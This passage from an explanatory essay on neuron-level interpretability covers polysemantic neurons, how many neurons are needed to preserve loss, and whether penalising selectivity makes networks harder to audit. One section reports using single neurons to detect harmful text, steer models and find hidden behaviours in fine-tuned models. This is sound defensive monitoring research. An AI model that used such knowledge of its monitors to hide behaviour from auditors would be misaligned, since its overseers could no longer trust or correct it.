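The first test is easier than it sounds. If a neuron responds only to Colorado, the description "American states" would also beat random text nearly every time, because most random passages don't mention a state. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. The second result is more impressive because the description has to reproduce activations that the model uses.

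Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have one role, or one that matters far more than the others, but some are genuinely polysemantic. They also found that a neuron's strong activations matter most. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the tested neurons' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai repeated the last test on 23 models and got a less tidy picture. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, and one of its sub-networks, the shared expert, is always on. Goodfire had left the shared expert untouched. Counting it raises the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule from about 8% to about 18%, although ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

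Larger models also need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons needed per token to keep the loss within 2.9% rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Even if every neuron had a clear description, a person couldn't follow an explanation made up of 286,000 descriptions.

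One can also define a neuron's meaning by its effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both in questions about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in questions about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. By this definition the neuron has one meaning, even though its inputs suggest two unrelated ones. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

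They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent related concepts. So information can be spread over many neurons and still be readable. A good explanation in this case needs both single neurons and distributed representations, which Leavitt and Morcos contrast.

#### What the dispute leaves open

These results don't resolve Nanda's broader worry that understanding much of what each neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times reports the example of a neuron for pointed objects that might play a part in a harmful plan when a neuron for socks is also active. Describing each neuron separately wouldn't reveal that. Researchers would have to test combinations of neurons, and there are far more combinations than neurons.

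The dispute also can't settle whether networks should be trained to be more or less selective, because the language-model studies only examined how readable neurons are after ordinary training. Even if Qwen3-32B's neurons are readable in 90% of cases, the model might predict text equally well if training had made them unreadable, just as network B performs as well as network A.

In Cammarata's image-model experiments, the last layer of the original InceptionV1 had almost no easily interpretable neurons. After architectural changes meant to help deep layers learn, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. This suggests that networks can become more interpretable without any reward for selectivity. It doesn't show that interpretable neurons make a network more accurate, since the same changes could improve learning and interpretability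 separately.

### What a penalty could cost

If single neurons are useful for monitoring a model, a selectivity penalty might not be worth using even when it leaves accuracy unchanged. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons in openly available language models to detect harmful text, steer the models' behaviour and look for hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered behaviour about as well as trained methods.

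The advantage of this approach is that it needs no labels or extra training. In network A, someone who notices that a unit responds to cats has a cat detector. In network B, the best single unit for finding cats responds just as strongly to dogs. The weighted sum $(u_1+u_2-u_3)/2$ detects cats perfectly, but finding the weights requires labelled pictures or a search through combinations.

That is a minor problem if the person already knows what to look for, since a simple classifier can learn the weights. It matters more in an audit for unexpected behaviour, where nobody has labelled examples of the behaviour yet. A neuron with a strange but clear response might reveal it, whereas the same information spread over hundreds of neurons would be easier to miss. Unsupervised methods such as sparse autoencoders might recover it, but they require training and checking another model.

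How much the penalty hinders interpretation also depends on how the network satisfies it. If the network only adds a constant to every response, an auditor can subtract the constant and lose nothing. If it moves selectivity into combinations of units, the information survives but is harder to find. If it stops representing the information in that layer, neither single neurons nor combinations will reveal it there. One could measure this by training networks with and without the penalty and comparing the best single-neuron detector with a classifier that uses the whole layer. If only the single-neuron detector did worse under the penalty, the penalty would have made the network harder to read without removing the information.
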